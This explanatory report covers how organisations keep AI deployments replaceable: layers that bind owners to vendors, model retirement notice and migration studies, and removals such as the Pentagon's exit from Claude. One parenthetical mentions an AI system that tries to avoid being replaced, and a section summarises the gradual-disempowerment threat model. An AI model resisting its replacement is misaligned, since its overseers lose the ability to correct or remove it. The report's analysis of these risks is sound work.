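# Keeping AI deployments replaceable: portability, second vendors, expiry dates and switching drills

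## What makes an AI deployment replaceable?

An AI deployment is an AI model together with the prompts, data, memory, tools, code and staff habits that one organisation has built around it. A deployment is replaceable if its owner can remove the system or switch to another at a known and tolerable cost. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes written instructions and returns text, code or decisions. Many organisations rent the model from a vendor such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, paying per request, and the vendor decides when to change it or switch it off.

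Replacing a model usually takes more code when the application does more than send a prompt and read the reply, even if the model's name fills only one line. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined public code where developers had replaced models that vendors were retiring. The median change added 6 lines in applications that only sent a prompt and read the reply. It added 63 where the model called tools or worked as an agent (taking several steps by itself), 155 where it searched a document store, and 693 where developers had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on their own examples). In a smaller set that two people checked by hand, the figures were 7 lines for prompts alone and between 224 and 411 for the other kinds. The ranking among those other kinds is therefore uncertain, but both sets show a large gap between them and prompt-only applications.

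A hypothetical insurer runs its claims assistant on one vendor's model, with retrieval, memory and tools. The assistant handles 10,000 claims a month and costs $2 million a year, or about $17 a claim.

| Layer | In the insurer's assistant |
|---|---|
| Model | One vendor's language model, rented by the request |
| Prompts | Standing instructions on policy rules, tone and when to pass a claim to a person |
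| Fine-tuned weights | None: the insurer uses the model as sold |
| Retrieval data | Policy wordings and past decisions, indexed for search |
| Memory | Notes the assistant keeps on claimants and open claims |
| Tool connections | Links to the payment, document and email systems |
| Surrounding code | The program that feeds claims in and checks the form of what comes out |
| Staff skills | What the claims handlers can still do unaided |

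### Which layers bind the owner to a supplier

Prompts transfer between models better than their reputation suggests, and they rarely block a move, though the experimental results are mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) took prompts tuned for one model, tested them on others with a language-reasoning test, and found an average accuracy change of −1.4%. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that 31 of 49 such transfers improved results on chess puzzles and 16 worsened them. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes moving a commercial question-answering system with 5.3 million chats a month to new models. Rewriting the prompt for one of the replacements brought no clear gain over the old wording. Still, Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warns in IT Brew's *AI agents are making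 vendor switching messier* that nobody can assume a new model will react to a prompt as the old one did. An owner cannot know in advance whether a prompt will do better or worse on a new model, and needs a set of test cases with known good answers to find out.

The vendor may also host those tests. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for three of its hosted products: reusable prompts, the evaluation service and Agent Builder (a tool for assembling workflows). A customer using all three had to migrate them by that date, even if it was happy with the model.

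Fine-tuned weights can't be transferred to a different base model, because fine-tuning adjusts the internal numbers of one specific model. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model when it shuts down the base model, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers of its self-serve service can't start new fine-tuning jobs. The training examples can be reused with another model if someone kept them.

Retrieval depends on a particular model in a less obvious way. The insurer owns the documents and any model can read them, but the search index depends on an embedding model, a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Different embedding models produce incompatible numbers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, tested several ways of reusing an old index after a change of embedding model. All of them still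 required re-encoding every document before the old index could be retired; they changed only when that work had to be done and how well search performed in the meantime. One shortcut translates the new model's queries into the old model's numbers. In a typical upgrade, the best of five kinds of translator reached 64% of the new model's recall (the share of relevant documents it finds), while the old model itself reached 94.7%.

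This dependence is real but limited. Re-encoding hundreds of millions of documents takes days of computing, and an insurer has far fewer. The dependence is also on the embedding model, which need not come from the language model's vendor. Losing both models on the same day would be much worse, because the insurer could not query its old index without the old embedding model. A translator at 64% could then be worth using.

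Memory makes a model harder to replace, because its successor can't recover facts that the memory leaves out. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small open models, Llama and Qwen, each turn 48 scripted histories into memory, then quizzed each model on its own memory and the other's. With free-form notes, Qwen answered 47% of questions correctly from its own notes and 34% from Llama's, while Llama answered 38% correctly from its own and 48% from Qwen's. When the models filled in records with a fixed structure instead, it made almost no difference which model had written them. About 80% of the shortfall with notes arose because the facts were never written down. Rewriting the notes without the original history didn't bring them up to 90% of the new model's own standard in any of the 48 cases. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 cases,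 but Llama reached it in none because it kept running out of room to write. These were small models on an artificial task, but the lesson probably applies in practice. An insurer can rebuild its assistant's memory from the original correspondence, but may not be able to if it has kept only the notes.

The software around the memory also matters. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents' rules for saving and retrieving memories are usually specific to one framework or store, so moving means rewriting them. But *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes one agent, designed for portability, that kept its long-term memory when it moved from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, though a single case cannot separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the software.

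Tool connections and surrounding code make a model harder to replace when they depend on a particular format. Casey and colleagues dropped two candidate models because neither could reliably produce the structured output that the rest of the product needed. A third had similar trouble until they put examples in the prompt. Each of these problems is small, but they accumulate. *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don't Need AI Lock-In* (Smith, 2026) describes this happening at universities, where staff build workflows and custom assistants on a platform, other systems connect to it, and after a few years leaving means undoing all of these dependencies.

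Staff skills are an unusual layer because losing them ties the owner to AI in general, not to a particular vendor. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models this effect mathematically. Each worker either does a task unaided, at a value equal to their skill (between 0 and 1), or uses AI, at a fixed value *b*. Skill climbs towards 1 with practice and decays towards 0 with reliance on AI, and workers tend to copy colleagues who do better. A population of experts takes up AI only if *b* exceeds 1. Once everyone relies on AI, *b* must fall below 0.32, at the model's default settings, before unaided work spreads again, because anyone who goes back starts with almost no skill. Between 0.32 and 1, either state sustains itself. The lower threshold depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget. This is theory, and the model's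 main version assumes that AI is worth the same to a novice as to an expert. Still, it describes a difficulty that appears when the owner stops using AI, grows with every year of use, and can't be reduced by exporting files.

### Time, cost and quality

An owner can measure a deployment's replaceability by the time to switch to a fallback, the cost to switch and the quality lost. The fallback is whatever does the work once the current system is gone. Time to switch runs from the decision to leave until the fallback handles the full load. Cost to switch covers everything spent or lost along the way, including retraining, testing and disruption. Quality lost is how much worse the fallback performs on the same cases. For the insurer, each month without any fallback leaves 10,000 claims waiting, and each percentage point of extra errors means 100 more wrong decisions a month.

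Quality needs a yardstick, and the incumbent supplies one. Casey and colleagues treated their old model's answers as the standard that any replacement had to meet, which spared them from defining good service from scratch. Goyal and Ray give a formula for the memory layer:

retained performance = (score on inherited memory − chance) ÷ (score on own memory − chance)

Chance was effectively zero in their tests, so Qwen reading Llama's notes retained about 72% of performance (0.34 ÷ 0.47). They pair this with a cost to recover, which is the price of the cheapest repair that restores a chosen share of performance, such as 90%. If no repair does, the cost is infinite. The pairing is sensible because a switching cost means little without a stated performance target.

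The three numbers don't capture every loss. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, count a system as replaceable only if its owner can substitute a model, or run in a reduced mode, without losing continuity of policy, the audit trail or human authority. An insurer that switched in a week with no drop in accuracy would fail that test if it could no longer show why it had refused last year's claims.

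All of these figures depend on what replaces the incumbent. Moving to a newer version from the same vendor leaves the contract, the tool connections and usually the memory store unchanged, so most of the work is retesting. Moving to another vendor can affect every layer except the staff's skills. Removing AI altogether makes most of the technical layers irrelevant and depends instead on whether enough people and older software remain. Most of the evidence concerns the easiest of these moves. Of the migrations in Kim's data that named a destination, only 8% went to a different provider. The insurer therefore can't infer much from smooth version upgrades about how it would fare if it had to leave its vendor, and can infer even less about how it would fare without AI.

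### Why owners might want to be able to leave

Ordinary supplier risk is reason enough for many customers to keep an AI deployment replaceable. Wei and Shu point out that a supplier can change a customer's options without ill intent by restricting uses, updating the model, raising the price, or suspending access. They are writing about the 2026 dispute in which the Pentagon came to treat Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as a supply-chain risk, but any of these changes could also happen to an insurer.

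The other reason concerns society as a whole. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well, but with no guarantee. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers, for example, cannot ignore them for long. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Losses of influence in one area then spread to others, as when economic power brings political influence. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an existential catastrophe.

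No AI has to plot for this to happen. (A system that tries to avoid being replaced is a separate danger.) Each one may do exactly what its owner asked, while firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human influence declines. The argument does depend on that premise, so readers who doubt it have reason to give the conclusion less weight.

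The link to a single deployment is practical. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The two reasons for replaceability require different measures. If the insurer can swap one vendor's model for another's, it has dealt with much of its supplier risk but relies on AI as much as before. Only the ability to handle claims with no AI, or with much less of it, is relevant to disempowerment, and a firm has the least commercial reason to pay for that ability. Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because they sacrifice value and so give people a motive to get round them.

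Official guidance already addresses part of this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the provisions of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, now under revision, in *AI RMF Core* (2023). Govern 1.7 calls for procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely". Under Manage 2.4, organisations should have working mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use. Other provisions call for contingency processes when high-risk third-party systems fail, and for considering viable alternatives that use no AI. *Decommission*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, makes clear that decommissioning covers the entire production system. The NIST provisions set no time limit, so an organisation could satisfy Govern 1.7 with a procedure that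 takes two years.

### Four ways to keep the option open

Portability is the ability to take data, settings and workflows out of one system and use them in another. It comes partly from law, as with the switching rights in the EU's Data Act, and otherwise from design and contract. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that buyers should think about exit when writing the contract, and doubted that many contracts deal properly with taking out data, models and agents. Vendors sometimes provide transfer tools themselves, at least for bringing data in. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announced tools that import memories and chat history from rival assistants into its Gemini app. Those tools are for consumer accounts, so they would not help the insurer.

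A second vendor gives the owner an alternative to switch to. Smith recommends that a university run its own layer above the models, with common rules for identity, data access and security, so that the models underneath can change. Of the migrations in Kim's data with a named destination, 16% added another provider alongside the original. A second contract is easy to sign, but it protects the insurer only if the second vendor's model can do the claims work with the insurer's own prompts, records and tools, and if the two vendors don't fail together.

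An expiry date makes ending a deployment the default. Under a sunset clause, an authorisation ends on a set day unless someone decides to renew it. Vendors already impose a form of expiry when they retire models. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and it names a recommended successor. A vendor's retirement date prompts customers to consider which newer model to use. If the insurer's board set its own date, it could consider whether the assistant should keep handling claims at all.

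A switching drill moves real or realistic work off the incumbent system and measures the result. It is the most direct way to learn, before an emergency, how long a switch would take, what it would cost and how much quality would suffer. Drills may also preserve human skills. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a modelling study of dependence on AI, recommends "fire drills" and finds that doing a fifth of tasks without AI preserves 92% more human capability than its baseline when the AI is highly capable. For the insurer, a fifth is 2,000 claims a month. It would have to pay handlers to process them without the assistant, for a benefit that has so far been shown only in a model.

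## How do organisations cope when a model is retired?

A hosted model runs on the vendor's computers, so when the vendor shuts it down, requests to it fail and any application built on it needs a replacement. By contrast, a developer can keep using an old version of an ordinary software library long after its maintainers have moved on. Vendors call a model "deprecated" from the day they announce its retirement, and it normally keeps working until the shutdown date. During this notice period, the customer has to find a replacement, test it and put it into service.

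### How much notice vendors give

OpenAI promises a minimum notice period for each class of model, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets one minimum for all publicly released models. According to Kim, Google publishes an earliest possible shutdown date when it releases a stable Gemini model and sets the actual date later.

| Vendor | Promised notice | A recent retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models; three for specialised variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: six months, ending 11 December 2026 |
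| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.1: 61 days, ending 5 August 2026 |
| Google | An earliest date at release for stable Gemini models; two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: a year or more, ending 1 June 2026 after a postponement |

These promises can change. An older version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* offered at least six months, qualified by a footnote, so the company appears to have cut its minimum by two-thirds. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down in three months, although its policy allows that period for specialised variants, which neither model resembles. One complaint on OpenAI's developer forum is that the announcement came "without required notice". The policy also lets OpenAI move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Google's one-year promise for Gemini doesn't cover all its products. Its changelog, reproduced in Tech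 Dev Notes (2026), shows nine weeks between the announcement and the shutdown date for the image generator Imagen 4.

Notice also depends on how a customer gets the model. All these periods apply to the API, the interface through which programs call a model. People who used GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app had about two weeks. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove the model on 13 February, having already removed it once and brought it back after complaints. Anthropic warns customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them. Customers of an intermediary are even further removed from the model vendor. Make, an automation service, told its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows calling two Claude models would fail after that date unless they edited them. If the hypothetical insurer had bought its claims assistant from a software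 firm, it might never see the model vendor's email.

Google may be making model retirements less disruptive. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records that on 1 December 2026 it announced automatic routing for some Gemini models alongside new retirements, so existing integrations may keep working. If this means requests to a retired model go to another model, customers avoid an outage but end up running a model they haven't tested.

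### What open-source developers do with the notice

Kim provides the only broad measurement of how customers respond to a retirement. Kim searched GitHub, where developers store and share code, for commits (saved changes) whose descriptions paired a retired model's name with words such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Of these, 5,139 matched a retirement that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had announced, and 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down, so their timing could be measured.

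Keyword matching catches many commits that aren't migrations, so two researchers independently labelled a sample of 300 matches. They agreed that only 62% were genuine moves away from a retired model. The rest mostly refreshed a list of models, edited documentation or moved onto the model in question. False matches were more common before shutdown dates, which made developers look more punctual than they were. In the raw data, 72% of apparent migrations came after the shutdown. When Kim weighted each group of commits by its share of genuine migrations, the estimate rose to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. This correction is large for one based on 50 hand-read commits per group, but even the uncorrected figure shows that most migrations came after the shutdown.

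The median migration happened 39 days after the shutdown. Of the late migrations, only 9% happened within a week and 55% within three months. For the insurer, 39 days with no assistant and no fallback would leave about 13,000 claims waiting.

A late migration doesn't always mean the application had broken. The two readers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a product in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of breakage, and 14% as tidying up. Given how many migrations were late, this means roughly a third of all migrations repaired something that had visibly failed. The paper's abstract equates "after shutdown" with "after the application had started failing", which is more than this breakdown supports.

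Some failures also went unnoticed because the application replaced the error with an apology, an empty result or a default answer. This happened in about 8% of genuine migrations. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. This kind of failure would worry an insurer more than an outage. If its claims assistant responded to an error by reporting that a file needed no further checks, work would continue and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

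#### Does longer notice help?

Kim's findings suggest that longer notice, such as a year, helps organisations migrate on time. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API (a service for building assistants, not a single model), only 13–14% of migrations were late. When Anthropic retired models with 60 to 76 days' notice, 79% to 97% were late. In a regression, a notice period about 2.7 times as long was associated with roughly three-quarters lower odds of a late migration.

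But the contrast depends heavily on that one service. Four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice had late shares of 59%, 79%, 81% and 97%, which overlap almost entirely with Anthropic's at two months' notice. Across all 13 retirements, the correlation between notice and lateness is only suggestive (−0.53, p = 0.06). Replacing the Assistants API also meant rewriting code rather than just changing a name, which may have prompted people to plan.

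The 13% is probably too low as well. OpenAI closed the service on 26 August 2026 and Kim's data end in September, so late fixes had about a month to appear. Across the study, 27% of late fixes arrived within a month. If the same pattern held here, the final late share would be a little over a third. This is a rough extrapolation, but a year's notice still looks far better than two months.

In early March 2026, Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June. Migrations away from the model stayed at 23 to 29 a week from February through July, with no rush before either date and no burst of repairs afterwards. By contrast, three of Anthropic's firm shutdowns each brought 25 times the usual weekly volume of fixes. A long notice period with a movable date may not work as a deadline, though Kim can't rule out that few of the sampled projects depended on the model.

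#### Habits that persist

Developers had written the model's name directly into their source code in 94% of migrations, and in 26% they had to change three or more files. Most just replaced one name with another. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite (tests that check whether things that used to work still do). AI coding assistants, credited as co-authors on 43% of matched commits, may make renaming, already the easy part of a migration, even easier.

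The applications with the most at stake were hardly better prepared. Between 58% and 74% of migrations were late whatever the architecture, even though fine-tuned applications needed far more new code than those that only sent prompts. Popular projects were as late as obscure ones. The few projects that already routed their calls through an abstraction layer, which lets developers change the model in one place, were just as late, although their fixes were fairly small.

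Previous experience of a retirement made no detectable difference to whether projects migrated on time. In the 85 projects that faced more than one retirement, 73% of migrations were late the first time and 73% were late on later occasions. The sample is small enough that the true rate could have risen or fallen by 13 percentage points. These projects do seem to have learned to fix the problem sooner, as the median delay after shutdown fell from 45 days to 22.

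Only 7% of migrations went to another provider, and the rate was the same whether or not the developer reported breakage.

These findings cover only code on GitHub where a commit message named the retired model. They leave out abandoned projects, and so miss some failures. Teams that keep the model's name in a setting outside the code can switch without a commit, so the study may miss some of the best-prepared users, and the 94% probably overstates how common hard-coding is. A company with paying customers also has stronger reasons to act on time than a hobbyist. Two companies have described how they switched models.

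### Two companies that tested first

The question-answering system that Casey and colleagues moved belongs to Verint, which sells software for customer-service centres. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models, and a retirement reaches each of them about once a year. This one ran on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The team wanted a procedure it could repeat cheaply, and settled on six steps:

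1. Keep only models that pass internal vetting for bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. Eleven did.
2. Drop any that can't reliably produce the required output format, which removed two.
3. Run the rest on test questions, count how often each declines to answer, and estimate how often it is right compared with the old model.
4. Drop any that decline much more often, respond more slowly or are less accurate. Four went.
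5. Check the style of the answers, and adjust the prompt if necessary.
6. Choose a combination that covers every region and type of input at the best price.

The estimate in step 3 is the most instructive part. Marking every answer by hand is too slow, so the team had another language model do it, but automated markers make mistakes. People therefore marked a sample of the same answers, which gave two error rates for the automated marker: how often it passes answers that are right (the true positive rate) and how often it passes answers that are wrong (the false positive rate). If right and wrong answers are assumed equally likely beforehand, then:

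probability that a passed answer is right = true positive rate ÷ (true positive rate + false positive rate)

On Verint's own test questions, the best marker passed 90.5% of right answers and 37.5% of wrong ones, so an answer that passed had a 71% chance of being right. A widely used off-the-shelf correctness measure passed 76% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones, which lowered that chance to 53%. A team relying on that measure would have learned almost nothing about which model to choose. Casey and colleagues then repeated the comparison many times with error rates drawn from the plausible range, which gave a range of likely differences between each candidate and the old model instead of a single score.

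They picked two replacements. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was an estimated 9.8 percentage points more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku on Verint's own questions (90% interval 4.2 to 16.2). Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which they needed for handling files, was 4.9 points more accurate (0.2 to 10.1). Both took little more than half as long as Claude 3 Haiku to respond. Anthropic's own newer model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, was the most accurate, but they didn't choose it because it cost more and was available in only one of the four non-US regions compared.

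The saving should come from reusing the hand-marked sample each time a model is retired, though the paper doesn't estimate how large it would be. The tests were all in English, though the system serves several languages, and the company's own set had only 51 questions. They also measured answers to stored questions, so they don't show how customers fared afterwards.

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe a less comfortable move at their company, Tursio, which sells a search tool that turns plain-English questions into database queries. The tool makes an average of 33 model calls per question. It first ran on GPT-4-32k, which OpenAI retired with a year's notice. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, but OpenAI gave three months' notice of GPT-4.5-preview's retirement before GPT-4-32k had shut down.

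Tursio's old prompts passed all of its tests on the original model, 98% on GPT-4.1, which the company eventually chose, and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less. It didn't sort results by date when a phrase like "over time" implied that it should, and it misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a date or time. GPT-4.5-preview made similar mistakes and also added remarks that the surrounding software couldn't read. Tursio's engineers rewrote the prompts to state rules that the old model had inferred, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test.

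Both perfect scores deserve somewhat less weight because the engineers had adjusted each set of prompts until the tests passed. Tursio, evidently aware of the problem, built a separate set of 110 questions from customers' workloads, sorted by difficulty. It now runs a new model on those questions first, fixes the prompts that fail, and repeats until everything passes. Only then does it run the original tests. If those reveal new failures, it adds to the 110 questions and starts again.

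Even at 98%, the same failure rate across the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims would mean 200 mishandled cases. The drop also contrasts with Verint's experience, where the old prompt worked well on new models without a rewrite. The task may explain the difference, since a customer-service answer can take many acceptable forms, whereas a database query with one wrong column name fails. An organisation whose model feeds other software should probably expect results like Tursio's.

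### OpenAI's mass retirement of October 2026

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI issued what Kim calls the largest deprecation notice to date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 11 models (including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1 and o4-mini) and six families of fine-tuned versions. All were due to shut down on 23 October, which gave customers six months and a day's notice.

The notice itself was hard to follow. Developers replying to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, pointed out that the email named a model that had already shut down in March. The email also included an embedding model by mistake, which OpenAI corrected. Anyone who acted on that error would have started re-encoding a search index unnecessarily. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) found that the official page still carried a sentence from 2023 exempting fine-tuned models from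 an older retirement, which customers could mistake for current guidance.

The recommended replacements also changed during the notice period. By August OpenAI was directing most users of the old models to the GPT-5.6 family, which its *Changelog* shows was released on 9 July, eleven weeks after the announcement. A team that had tested a replacement in May could therefore find that OpenAI now recommended a different one. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. It rejects some settings that older models accepted, such as a custom "temperature" (a control on how varied the answers are). An application that sends such a setting will fail on Astra even if it uses the right model name.

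Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported four days after the deadline that OpenAI had switched the models off on schedule. The number of applications that broke is unknown. OpenAI's changelog entry for 23 October announces a feature for scheduling automated tasks and doesn't mention the shutdown. The lack of public uproar is weak evidence that customers were ready, since most failures in Kim's data showed up only in repairs made over the next several months. If migrations follow the pattern of OpenAI's earlier six-month notices, more than half will come after the deadline.

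Users of fine-tuned models lost the most. Some wrote on the forum that they had spent a disproportionate amount of time on tuning, and one planned to move to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again. If the pattern in Kim's data holds, few users will follow through on such plans. The next models to be retired are GPT-5 and o3, on 11 December 2026, followed by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

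### What a routine retirement rehearses

When a model is retired, an organisation gets practice at upgrading. It has to find every place where it calls the model, test the replacement on realistic cases, and repair prompts, settings and output formats. If it does this properly, it also has a set of test cases and a record of what good answers look like. These would be just as useful in a move to another vendor, and they are the strongest reason to do more at each retirement than swap in the new model's name.

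The conditions are unusually favourable, though, because the old model keeps running for weeks or months and the customer can compare it with its successor side by side. OpenAI suggests asking Codex, its coding agent, to migrate a project to the recommended replacement. That reduces the work of upgrading but doesn't make it easier to change suppliers. An organisation could go through a dozen such retirements without exporting its data, negotiating with another supplier or finding out whether its memory store works elsewhere.

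Verint went further, replacing one maker's model with two from other makers. It could do this because it had already vetted alternatives and its products often rent models through cloud platforms that offer several makers' models. This is good evidence that a company can replace its models with notice and preparation, but much weaker evidence that it could cope with losing the platform, or with losing a model overnight, when it could no longer test replacements against the old system.

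Routine retirements give organisations no practice in working without AI. There is always a newer model to move to, so the insurer's claims handlers never have to take the work back. Each smooth upgrade also gives managers less reason to check whether the handlers still could.

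## What happened when AI systems in use had to be removed?

Three removals of AI systems in 2025 and 2026 were not routine. The US Defense Department had to drop a supplier during a dispute. Anthropic's customers lost access to the company's two newest models in one evening. OpenAI withdrew a model from ChatGPT, then brought it back because many users objected.

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
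|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | US government, 27 February 2026 | US government, 12 June 2026 | OpenAI, 7 August 2025 and again on 29 January 2026 |
| Warning | Six months | None | None the first time, 15 days the second |
| Fallback | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, once approved; some manual work | Anthropic's older models | OpenAI's newer models |
| Outcome | Use over by 5 October, about five weeks late | Fable 5 back after 19 days, with tighter safeguards | Restored within days, then retired in February 2026 |
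| Still in dispute | Whether the order was lawful; how good the replacements are | How serious the security flaw was | Whether the newer models were an adequate replacement |

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) to run on the US military's classified networks. Anthropic met the security requirements in late 2024 and in July 2025 announced a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic and the Pentagon then fell out over the terms of use. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human intervention, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

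On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the whole U.S. government to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a national security risk (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic over the summer, but the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon 2–1 in September, and 17 former officials have since asked the appeals court to rehear the case (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

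Connecting another model was the quick part of the switch. The Pentagon had a fallback on paper within hours of the blacklisting, when OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks. *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in Scientific American, puts the time needed to swap models at minutes. It quotes a source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on those networks, as saying it was "simple to swap out the models".

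Approval took much longer. Any replacement had to pass a security review before it could be used on a classified system, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. In March, Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer expected to need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic tools then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times's *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).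 Even for unclassified work, ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it on 31 August, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

People had also built workflows and agents around Claude. Palantir's Maven Smart Systems, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, relied on prompts and workflows that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Other developers expected to lose agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data.

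Kahn's description makes the job sound easier. On the classified networks, she said, Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to weapons. Both accounts are probably right about different users. Most people who ask a chatbot questions can switch to another one, but a few heavy users had built a great deal, and their work would have been the hardest to move.

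Retraining staff is easy to overlook because it doesn't show up in the software. Every model makes characteristic mistakes, and experienced users learn where to look for them. Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's errors while its replacement made different ones. If the hypothetical insurer changed models, its claims handlers could have the same problem, and comparing the two models' answers would not reveal it.

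#### Staff who didn't want to leave

The order met resistance from the people who had to carry it out. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between committing to a new vendor and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. These responses were sensible given that the removal might not last, but each slowed it down.

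Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". The official also said that staff were now doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in tools like Excel. This is the closest example of people taking work back from AI in the reporting on the three removals.

#### How complete was the move?

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that "about 90%" of the move off Anthropic was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of that report,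 gives the original target as the end of August and attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) argued that nobody had explained the delay. The delay of five weeks is about typical of the late migrations in Kim's data, though most of those developers had far less to move.

The process took a little over seven months, much less than Saunders's 12 to 18. Saunders may have been describing ordinary procedure, which the department could speed up for a priority like this. Michael didn't say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or tasks. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to make the exit look smooth. If his account of Maven and the June report of continuing tests are both right, Maven moved either before the other classified systems or soon after that report.

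There is even less evidence about quality. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither man's account included measurements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, rather than the replacement models.

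Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made the model, and that lesson didn't depend on the quarrel. The department has since added vendors on its unclassified side too. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that two more arrived in August. The exit also freed the Pentagon from limits that Anthropic had set on safety grounds, so readers who supported those limits may not want such moves to be easy.

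### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

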